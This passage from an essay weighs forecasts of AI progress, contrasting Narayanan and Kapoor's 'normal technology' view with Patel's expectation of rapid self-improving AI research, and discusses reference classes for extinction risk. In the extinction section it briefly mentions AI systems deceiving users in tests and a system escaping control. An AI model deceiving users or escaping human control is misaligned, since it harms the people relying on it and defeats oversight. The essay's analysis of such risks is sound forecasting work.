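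Narayanan and Kapoor made the longer case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They note that where safety matters most, organisations mostly still use simple statistical models that are decades behind the latest methods. One reason is that developers cannot foresee all the conditions in which a complex model will work. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. People may want it to be true, but that is not evidence about whether hospitals will adopt AI slowly.

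The record so far gives this view mixed support. As it predicts, AI has not had large effects on GDP and employment. But revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected, which suggests that customers in at least some industries have adopted AI quickly.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, has moved the other way. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but won olympiad gold in 2025, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

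Patel argues that AI research is even better suited to AI than mathematics is. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes a model better, which they can measure, whereas mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs. METR spent three months inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was already twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. If AI comes to do the research itself, the people and organisations that slowed earlier technologies might matter less, at least inside a laboratory.

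Critics doubt that the comparison with mathematics holds. One objection is that much of AI research consists of deciding what to measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel accepts that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, but expects narrow progress in AI research to remedy this. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

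Kapoor and colleagues compare AI's spread through society with that of earlier technologies, while Patel compares AI research with mathematics in the last three years. Patel's reference class is closer to the case in question but has only one member. Choosing between the two comparisons is the reference-class problem again, and the past cannot settle it because each comparison was accurate about something different. AI's abilities have improved faster than most people expected, while the economy as a whole has changed about as slowly as they expected.

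Researchers who agree on most of the facts still differ about timing. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a median of 2040 for full automation and a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself so effectively, without more computing power, that years of progress happen in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind AI 2027, puts that chance above 50%. They agree that the difference is not huge and that a serious plan is needed even at the lower figure.

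### Extinction and its missing reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI lack a valid reference class, so governments should not base policy on them. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident because millions of similar drivers have had or avoided one. There are no comparable records of species that built machines more capable than themselves. The estimates vary widely, which supports their argument. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

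Even if past technologies are an appropriate reference class for AI, the fact that none of them wiped out humanity is only weak evidence about the risk. Suppose there have been thirty comparable technologies. If each had carried a 3% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving all of them would have been 40%. If each had carried a 0.38% risk, it would have been 89%. Survival is therefore only about twice as likely under the superforecasters' lower estimate as under the experts'. Even that ratio may overstate the evidence, since nobody could have lived to record any other outcome.

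The lack of a reference class also does not make a low estimate the default. Governments have to decide how much to spend on the danger, and one that spends nothing is acting as if the risk were very small or nothing could reduce it. Engineered pandemics that could kill everyone also lack a reference class, yet few people conclude that governments should ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that governments should prefer measures that help under many estimates, such as making society more resilient, over ones that make sense only if a particular number is right. This is close to robust satisficing and has the same weakness, because someone must still decide which possibilities to consider.

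Forecasters can also divide the question into parts, some of which have precedents. For example, they can study how often AI systems deceive their users in tests, or how quickly governments have responded to new dangers. This reduces the guesswork but does not eliminate it, because the final steps, from a system escaping control to everyone dying, have no precedents.

### Observations that would favour each view

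An observation helps to decide between two views only if one view made it more likely than the other. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep solving well-defined problems, as does Patel, so AI proving another famous theorem would not help much to decide between their views. The economy's normal behaviour so far does not help much either, because Patel expects the large changes to come later.

Even a dramatic outcome may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an observer considers Erdil and Kokotajlo equally credible, and takes Erdil to give a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and Kokotajlo 50%. The observer should put 71% on Kokotajlo's view if the explosion happens, and still 38% if it does not. Erdil's predictions for 2027, which include AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed, may also distinguish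 between views about slower kinds of progress.

Open-ended research is a more useful test because the views differ about it and results could arrive soon. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. The experts' median estimate rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18% when they supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Supposing that AI had beaten people at research tasks lasting a day would hardly have changed their estimates, because many already expected that by 2027.

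Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their own research tests as models improve. If expert reviewers begin to accept papers that agents wrote without help, and new models then arrive much faster, Patel's view gains support. If agents keep failing while their benchmark scores rise, the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe is real and AI research still depends on people. Their claim about society needs a separate test, since AI could automate its own research while hospitals, courts and schools adopt it no faster than they adopted computers. If a hospital system or government department reorganised its work around AI within a year or two, and many others followed, that would be evidence against their claim.
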